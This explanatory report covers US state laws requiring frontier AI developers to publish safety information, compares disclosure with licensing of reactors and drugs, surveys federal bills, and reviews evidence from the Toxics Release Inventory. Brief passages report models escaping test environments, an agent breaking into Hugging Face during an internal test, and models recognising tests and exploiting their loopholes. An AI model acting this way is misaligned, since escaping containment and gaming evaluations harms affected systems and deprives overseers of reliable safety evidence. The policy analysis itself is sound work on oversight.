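# Requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety information, and designing local oversight bodies to use it

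## Safety disclosure and local oversight: the starting point

Safety disclosure means that the companies building the most capable AI models publish what they know about the dangers of those models and what they are doing about them. Until recently, this was voluntary for American companies. California made it a legal duty in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Local oversight comes from older industries. Around some nuclear power stations and chemical works, a standing committee of residents and local officials meets the operator, questions its managers and reports back to the neighbours. The two belong together because a published document does little good unless somebody reads it, understands it and can press the company about the gaps.

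### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on very broad data, so that it can do tasks as varied as writing software, answering chemistry questions and summarising contracts, and so that other firms can build products on it. European Union law calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "frontier models" only for the most capable foundation models.

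A statute needs a definition precise enough for a company to tell whether its models are covered. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes any further training that the company adds after the first run. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, so a company would need around 13,000 of them running continuously to reach it in three months.

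A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. In the findings of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is over the threshold. That is hard at the moment because the law's coverage depends first on the amount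 of computing used in training, which the developer knows and the public usually doesn't.

### What safety information is, and who has it

Safety information takes several forms. A risk assessment is the developer's judgement of how a model could contribute to serious harm and how likely that is. It is based on test results, such as whether the model can talk a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network unaided. Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent such harm, from filters on the model's answers to security around its weights (the numerical values that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Incidents are cases where something went wrong anyway, such as a model getting out of its test environment and into somebody else's computer system, which happened at more than one company in 2026. Plans can include which test results would make the developer hold back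 a release.

Developers publish most of their safety information in two documents. A safety framework (the state laws call it a "frontier AI framework") describes in general how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, accompanies the release of a particular model. It describes the model's uses and limits, and large developers also include a summary of their risk assessment.

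The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model escaping the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice or a hiring tool that discriminates.

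Developers hold nearly all of this information, mostly because the important tests happen before release, when nobody else has the model. In 2025, for example, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Outsiders could not have run those tests at the time. They see even less of models that companies use only internally.

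Expertise adds to the imbalance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, observes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also do much of their own testing, so the maker of a model is also its main assessor. Bommasani and colleagues surveyed the industry's practices and found "systemic opacity in key areas", with the public lacking information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release.

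Developers hold nearly all the safety information about their models, but outsiders can learn some of it. Independent researchers can test a model once it is on sale, and employees sometimes talk. Developers can also miss things about their own models, and a disclosure law can't make them publish what they have missed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

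### Four terms that are easy to mix up

A publication duty is a legal requirement to make specified information public, not just to give it to a regulator. For example, California requires large frontier developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites. It also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but this is not a publication duty because the office keeps the summaries confidential.

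Licensing forbids an activity or a product until a regulator has approved it. A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, however much the company has published about its trials. The filing requirement in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is much closer to registering a business. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs, but the statement the act describes consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts. The model does not have to pass a test or get the state's approval.

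Accountability is the ability of outsiders to demand an explanation from an organisation and to bring about consequences if the explanation is inadequate. For example, a town council can hold the manager of the waterworks accountable for a spill if it can summon the manager and end the contract. Reading about the spill in the newspaper doesn't give a resident that power, although the council may have learned of the spill the same way. Publishing safety information is likewise often necessary for accountability, but not sufficient.

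A local oversight body is a standing committee of residents, local officials or their nominees that monitors one hazardous site or operator and can question it. French nuclear power stations have such bodies, called local information commissions, which include elected officials, trade unions and environmental groups.

### From promises to statutes

The law on frontier AI disclosure is very young. Its main dates fit in a short list.

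- May 2024: At a government summit on AI in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. No law stood behind the promise.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and asked a group of academics for advice.
- August 2025: The European Union's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, part of its AI Act, began to apply. These duties run mostly towards regulators and the businesses that build on a model, and less towards the general public.
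- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records.
- December 19, 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act. According to Mondaq (2026), she signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.
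- July 6, 2026: Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but National Law Review (2026) notes that many of the substantive duties, among them the published framework and a yearly outside audit, start only in 2028.
- September 29, 2026: President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House.

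The three state laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" that Illinois adopted from the other two states and extended. The template draws heavily on what companies were already doing. California's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had established publishing frameworks as good practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They therefore made publication compulsory and made it illegal for a large frontier developer to depart from its own framework, so the company still writes most of the rules it must follow.

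SB 53 was a deliberate retreat from the bill that Newsom had vetoed. An analysis for the California Assembly calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and describes transparency as its means to both safety and accountability. GovAI's argument for this kind of law is that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people unprotected, so a sensible first step is a law that produces evidence for later ones.

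Washington has no such statute and relies on the accord of September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of internal and external control, including independent audits, and adds that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. As the magazine describes them, none of the four layers commits the companies to publish anything; the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

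The federal position could change soon. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, though as of late November 2026 no federal statute overrode them. The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The original version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. But *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants a version that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. More states may pass their own laws in the meantime. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator says he will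 bring back a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

### The two questions

Anyone drafting or judging a law of this kind has to decide whether publication should be compulsory and whether developers should pay for bodies through which the public can use what they publish.

Three states require frontier AI developers to publish safety information, but that doesn't settle whether such a requirement is a good idea. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when almost none of them had to. A sceptic can fairly ask what a law adds if the leading companies publish anyway. That depends on the companies that publish little, on whether the others would keep publishing once it became awkward, and on whether anyone can tell if the documents are true. Others object that disclosure is too weak a requirement, and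 that if these models really could contribute to dozens of deaths, the state should make developers get permission.

None of the three state statutes creates a community committee, so they offer no precedent for designing local oversight bodies. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium that includes labour and consumer representatives, but its job is to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and it dissolves once it delivers the plan. New York creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois gives the work to its existing emergency management agency. Residents can read the published documents, contact the developer, and report a critical safety incident (one of the serious events that developers themselves must report) to the state. Only the state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the publication rules.

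Cities and counties have little room to impose this oversight themselves. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted from 2025 onwards that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. In either state, a city ordinance requiring a developer to answer to a local committee would very likely conflict with state law, but a committee created by the state would not.

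It is also unclear whom a "local" committee for a frontier model would represent. A reactor has fairly identifiable neighbours, but a frontier model runs in data centres in many places and serves customers everywhere. Legislators who want a committee have to settle this question before deciding anything else. Funding the committee is easier, because an existing method could be used. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, with each company paying its share.

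## Choosing between a duty to publish and a duty to get permission

The three state laws let the company that made a frontier model decide whether to release it. A California developer can publish a risk assessment that alarms experts and release the model the same day, as long as its own safety framework allows that. New York's legislature passed a ban in 2025 on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments in March 2026 removed it.

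Several members of Congress now want the federal government to be able to refuse permission to frontier AI developers. It has had that power over nuclear reactors and medicines for decades, so we can examine what a duty to get permission involves and what it has needed to work.

### How a reactor gets a licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, and its predecessor licensed nearly all the reactors now running in the United States in two stages. A company needed a permit to build a plant and later a licence to operate it. Both stages followed much the same steps.

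1. The company files an application. Its core is the safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and then works through a set of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, to show that radiation outside the plant would stay within legal limits.
2. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review. If it is, they open a docket (a numbered public file) and announce it in the government's official gazette. The application goes into the docket, and so do the letters between the staff and the company, minus trade secrets and security details.
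3. The staff compare the application with a published review plan and send the company written questions. The company answers them or changes the design. The staff then publish their own safety evaluation, and a standing committee of outside experts writes a separate public letter.
4. Anyone whom the plant could affect may request a hearing, normally within 60 days of the notice. Living nearby is usually enough to qualify. The harder requirement is to name a specific error or omission in the application and support it with facts or expert opinion. A panel of administrative judges, usually one lawyer and two technical specialists, hears the dispute.
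5. The commission grants the licence, grants it with conditions, or refuses.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its power over nuclear plants after licensing them. It stations inspectors at every plant, and in March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Licensing takes years, though usually less time than construction. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia, under a newer procedure that merges the two stages. It received the licence in February 2012, and the first reactor entered service in July 2023. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so some of the details above are changing.

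### How a drug gets approved

A drug company needs permission before it can give a new medicine to the first patient. After laboratory and animal tests, the company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application to begin human trials. The trials may start 30 days later unless the agency objects, and an ethics committee must also agree. The trials usually run in three phases, growing from a few dozen people to several hundred or several thousand.

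The company then applies for approval to sell the drug and hands over the trial data. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the file is complete. It then aims to decide on a new kind of drug within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Its physicians and statisticians often rerun the analysis from individual patients' records, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The law requires evidence that the drug is safe and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. If the file falls short, the FDA sends a "complete response letter" that lists the faults, and the company can't sell the drug.

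If the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market. Under a 1938 law, however, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after filing its application unless the agency acted. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, had no proof that it was dangerous. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until news arrived from Germany that the drug was causing severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. Several of the AI proposals described below would allow it for frontier models.

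### What each system asks, and of whom

The state laws on frontier AI look much more like the rules for chemical plants than like reactor licensing. Most chemical plants need pollution permits and usually a local planning decision, but no federal safety approval to operate. A plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance must also file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency, and the public can read part of it. The agency can inspect the plant and fine it, but doesn't approve the plan before the plant opens.

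Under licensing, the applicant has to show that the product is safe enough, so a gap in the evidence counts against the company. This is why Kelsey could hold up thalidomide without knowing what was wrong with it. Under a publication duty, the company can release the product despite such a gap, unless somebody finds a violation of the law.

The two duties also differ in who is supposed to act. A licensing agency has to read the file and reach a decision. Journalists, customers, insurers, rival firms and employees can all read published information, and any of them may notice something the agency would have missed, but none of them has to read it or act on it. The penalties differ too. In California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. A reactor operator that loses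 its licence can no longer run the plant.

Licensing agencies can approve harmful products. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Agencies can also refuse or delay useful products, which is harder to see because the people who would have benefited never find out. Licensing is also expensive. In 2024 the NRC had nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million, most of which it recovers from the companies it regulates. The FDA charges over $4 million to review one application that contains clinical data. A publication duty needs little more than a few officials to check that the documents exist, but it leaves the expensive work of judging their quality to whoever chooses to do it.

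### A licence informs the regulator

Licensing adds a veto, but it doesn't always give the public everything a publication duty would. Reactor licensing nearly does, because of the docket. Until recently, drug licensing did not, because the FDA published its reviews of drugs it approved but kept its rejection letters confidential. The public learned only what the company chose to announce about a rejection.

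In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, published a study in the medical journal *BMJ* of what companies chose to disclose. They compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The press releases repeated 93 of the letters' 687 statements about the applications, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for 13 more the release matched nothing in the letter. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned it.

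Those announcements were voluntary, so the study can't predict how companies would behave under a law that lists what they must publish and punishes false statements. It does show that an expert regulator can know exactly what is wrong with a product while doctors, patients and investors don't.

In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 refusal letters, all for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about products that were still unapproved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed. The agency had previously treated a refusal as the company's private business, although nothing about approving drugs prevented it from publishing the letters.

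Frontier AI may already have a version of the same problem. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the president's executive order of June 2, 2026 explicitly disclaims any licensing or preclearance. The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. If ARI is right, American developers face an informal veto with no published standard, docket or right to a hearing.

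### The argument for publishing first

John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar view in their advice to California but also wanted some means of verification.

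A licensing agency needs a test that an applicant can pass or fail, and there isn't a good one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top score on a test, the test no longer shows which is better. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. A certificate goes out of date when the company updates the model. One of the three writers was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA) and another was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They support building an oversight body, so they aren't raising these problems as a reason to do nothing.

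A bad licensing test could be worse than no test, because companies would train models to pass it and the public would take approval as proof of safety.

The weakness of current safety tests is only a limited argument for requiring publication instead of permission, because tests too weak to support a licence are also too weak to reassure somebody reading a transparency report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It argued that the proposal's most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports, outside audits and evaluations, depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. Publication still copes better with weak tests, since readers can discount a doubtful result and no official approval depends on it.

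Regulators have also issued licenses before standards were settled. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, licensed the Dresden power station in Illinois in 1959 but adopted its general design criteria only in 1971. In between, its reviewers judged each plant case by case and allowed for what they didn't know by requiring wide safety margins, such as heavy containment buildings and sites away from large cities. Owners later paid for expensive changes to plants that the agency had already approved. Still, a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can restrict where and how a company uses it. For example, it could permit an AI developer to release a model to a few hundred vetted customers first.

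### The argument for requiring permission

The obvious objection to a duty to publish is that it doesn't block the release of any model. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. He argues that the US has long regulated products before they go on sale when they can affect many people's health and safety, and that dangerous AI capabilities, especially in cyberattack, are no longer theoretical.

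How much this choice matters depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can switch the model off, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the company can't get them back. A report published on the day the weights are released, however honest, is too late to help.

An incident in July 2026 shows that permission can also come too late. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model. A licence required only for release would not have covered that test. Drug law deals with the same problem by requiring permission before the first human trial, long before anyone applies to sell the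 drug. A similar AI law would have to cover companies' internal use of their models, and perhaps their training runs.

### What Congress has in front of it

By the first week of December there were three main bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a blocking power with a duty of care for AI firms but, unlike the December bills, would have displaced state AI laws.

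Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, a full licensing bill that would require approval before a release, on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capability. It is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. She says in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

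The FRONTIER Act was originally closer to a federal version of the state laws, and the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, presented it as a uniform national standard. Trahan, the Democratic co-author, has since revised it without him. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

Other bills are narrower. The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the NSA review whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system already in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, for licensing the company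 itself. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. This has some precedent in reactor licensing, where the NRC examines the applicant's technical competence and finances as well as the reactor's design.

AI companies have also made proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". Federal law would displace state laws on the same risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Nguyen and colleagues explain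 that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and that taking part would become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had proved itself. The result would be a licensing system in which industry pays the body that tests the models.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating. He thought it weaker than FRONTIER and arguably a step back from the government's existing ability to prevent a release. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on November 30 that includes safety testing with government authority to block models, evaluators embedded in companies, and risk assessments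 before training or internal use.

The White House still favours self-policing under the September accord, and Congress has not agreed on what a final law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Since the companies signed the accord, a White House body called the SI Force has added some pressure by giving developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues note.

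| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the government could do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval that every release needs |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Block it if the model looks unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but with no binding federal standards |
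| American AI Security Act | NSA | Hold it until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, unless the review runs late |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Recommend changes |
| September accord | Internal and external auditors | Nothing under the accord itself |

### Checking the proposals against reactors and drugs

A drug trial works as a basis for licensing because future patients will resemble those in the trial. Pre-release testing is a weaker basis for licensing frontier models, which Bengio and colleagues found can increasingly tell tests from real use. A month of testing may therefore measure how a model behaves when it is being tested. SAFE AI addresses this problem best, because evaluators who work inside a company can watch a model doing ordinary work for months. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside verifiers, so it matters a great deal who pays them. Nguyen and colleagues compare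 evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Licensing is also harder for AI models than for drugs, because a drug stays the same molecule while developers update their models constantly. Reactor law has a workable rule for changes. An operator can make minor changes to a plant without asking, but it needs the NRC's approval for any change that raises the risk or consequences of an accident more than minimally. The Gottheimer bill has a cruder rule, which requires a new review after any "substantial" modification, and OpenAI suggests thresholds for re-evaluation. Such thresholds are hard to write because a small amount of extra training can sometimes add a capability that nobody expected.

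The regulator needs its own experts, and it needs to be separate from the people whose job is to help the industry grow. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because critics no longer trusted it to do both. All three main bills would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose central mission is to promote American business. This is convenient because CAISI is already there, but one department would again both promote and regulate an industry. Gottheimer argues for using the NSA because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has both, but it is an odd choice for anyone who also wants the findings published.

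The NSA's deadline would be 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and MeriTalk reports that the developer could deploy if the government missed it. OpenAI wants the same rule for CAISI, even when a shortage of staff or hardware causes the delay. The motive is reasonable, since an underfunded office could otherwise hold up the entire industry by accident. But like the drug law of 1938, the rule makes the safeguard weakest when the regulator is overloaded. Opponents could also disable the regulator simply by cutting its budget.

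SAFE AI comes closest to the conditions under which licensing has worked. It covers internal use, has binding standards and doesn't rely on the developer to arrange its own tests. Its weakness, as Hashim and colleagues point out, is that most of its provisions would wait 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. MONITOR is a more straightforward licence, but as they describe it, approval applies only at release, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face could still happen. FRONTIER looks the weakest because it would let the government block a model without setting standards, and a developer whose model was refused would ask a court which rule it had broken.

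OpenAI's plan would require developers to publish the findings of the federal evaluation and explain how they had responded, though it would not require a licence. The other plans should copy this publication requirement. With it, the public would learn more about a doubtful model than patients learned about a rejected drug before 2025.

Self-policing does worse in nearly all these comparisons. Companies can start it immediately, but nobody outside them can compel a result. American nuclear operators also inspect one another's plants, but a government agency can shut a plant down.

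### Having both

A drafter can require both publication and permission, as US nuclear reactor licensing does. The company has to prove to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its reactor meets safety requirements, using a file that its neighbours can read.

A combined law for frontier AI could start by keeping the states' existing rules, with every frontier developer publishing its framework and transparency reports, because that needs no new agency or agreed test. The law could add an emergency power to halt a model at the same time, which would need a legal standard and a quick appeal but far fewer staff than reviewing every release. Advance approval would come later and apply only to models above a stated level of capability, before the company uses them internally or sells them. California may be heading the same way. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety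 Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's advisers recommended in November that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an immediate shutdown.

Whether the public benefited from the approval stage would depend on two rules. First, the regulator should publish its reasons for refusing a model or demanding changes, as well as for approving one, and redact details that would help an attacker. Without that rule, an AI regulator would probably fall into the FDA's old habit of withholding its reasons for refusals, and could justify it more easily because many of its findings would concern weapons and hacking. Second, a missed deadline should not count as approval. A regulator that needed more time could take a fixed extension if it publicly explained the delay, and after that the developer could go to court for a decision.

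The hearing is the part of the reactor system that would transfer worst to AI. Residents near a proposed plant have 60 days just to request a hearing, and the dispute itself can take many months, while the AI proposals allow about 30 days for the whole review. No ordinary citizen could read a system card, find an expert and file a well-supported objection in that time, but a standing committee that already followed the developer and had its own technical adviser might be able to.

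## Estimating what a publication duty will change

A combined law of this kind would start with publication, so in its first years it would protect the public only as much as published information can. The state AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But economists have measured the effects of older disclosure laws for thirty years, and the one they have studied most deals with toxic chemicals.

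### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed more than 2,000 people. Reports of smaller accidents and near misses at American plants followed. Bui and Mayer (2003) explain in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* that residents often didn't know which toxic substances their local plants used, so towns couldn't prepare for a leak. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

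Much of the act deals with accidents. Plants must tell the authorities which dangerous chemicals they store, and local emergency planning committees use that information to prepare. One section goes beyond accidents and created the Toxics Release Inventory, the country's first public database of the chemicals that plants release into the environment, including during normal operations.

A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees and makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Each year it files a separate form for each of those chemicals, stating how many pounds it released into the air, water and land. The list started with about 300 chemicals and had grown to 581 when Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed the programme in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. At first only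 manufacturers had to report, but power stations and metal mines had to as well from the 1998 reporting year.

The inventory sets no limit on what a plant may release. It doesn't require plants to install monitors either, so many of the figures are engineers' estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes them plant by plant. It released the first set, covering 1987, in June 1989 and gave printed copies to anyone who asked. Today anyone can search the data online. According to the EPA, more than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023 and released a total of 3.3 billion pounds, about two-thirds of it through land disposal, largely by metal mines.

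Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, which made the inventory famous. A 1995 presidential memo praised it as a strong incentive for businesses to find their own ways of preventing pollution, and many states passed similar right-to-know laws. Anyone who cites the 40% to support a new publication duty assumes that the fall was real and that publication caused it, and both assumptions need checking.

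### How a published number can change a company

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) sets out the steps between publishing a fact and changing a company's behaviour, any of which can fail. The information has to reach people who could use it, such as customers, investors, neighbours or officials. They have to take it into account and do something differently. The company has to notice the change and respond as legislators hoped.

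In 1997, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade from their hygiene inspection in the window, where people would see it just before choosing where to eat. Restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more money, and those with a C took in 1% less. Inspection scores rose. Fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, but later evidence doesn't support crediting the grades with that drop. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues found the same drop in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, and pointed out that a record salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced.

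Hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania failed at an early step between publication and changed behavior, because few patients knew about them and people having heart attacks can't compare hospitals.

Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems, after reviewing the research on each.

| System | Who was supposed to use it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | Investors | Highly effective |
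| Restaurant hygiene grades | Diners | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race and area | Community groups, regulators | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | Shoppers | Moderately effective |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Regulators, environmental groups | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Workers, employers | Moderately effective |
| Hospital mistakes | Patients, large buyers of health care | Ineffective |
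| Notice of plant closings | Workers, towns | Ineffective |

The ratings are judgements, and the restaurant rating would probably be lower today, but the pattern is still informative. The mortgage system worked partly because bank regulators considered a bank's lending record when it asked to merge with another bank, so the bank needed to listen to community groups at that point, while workers who learned that their factory would close in 60 days could do very little with the news.

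In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

### Who used the pollution figures

Journalists soon began covering the inventory. Bui and Mayer counted more than 430 stories in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the more pollution a company reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions.

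Hamilton also tested whether investors cared, using a method called an event study. The researcher works out how a company's shares usually move with the market, predicts their return for a particular day, and treats the gap as the effect of that day's news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b are estimated from the share's earlier price movements. On the day the EPA published the first inventory, the companies listed in it lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, and those that the press had also covered lost $6.2 million.

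A few million dollars is a small loss for a large manufacturer, and it may not have been a reaction to the inventory. Every company had its "event" on the same day, so any other bad news for heavy industry would look the same in the data. Bui and Mayer also report a criticism that Hamilton may have miscalculated the standard errors, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Bui found that oil companies in the inventory did no worse than those outside it. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova found no significant loss in 1989, but they found losses on the day after publication from 1990 to 1994. A more recent study, *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013), found that investors' reactions varied between three highly polluting industries.

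Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, examined whether companies polluted less after investors reacted. Of the 40 companies with the largest abnormal falls in share price, 32 went on to cut their releases relative to revenue. The group's average cut was 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other companies in the same industries. Only 11 of the 40 were among the 40 largest polluters, so the falls in share price had more to do with surprise than with the amount of pollution.

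The difference between 1.84 and 0.17 is large, but I would discount it somewhat. A company that reports surprisingly high pollution one year will often report less later, whatever happens to its share price, because the first year was unusual. It may also have more cheap ways to cut pollution than its rivals. The companies reported all the figures themselves.

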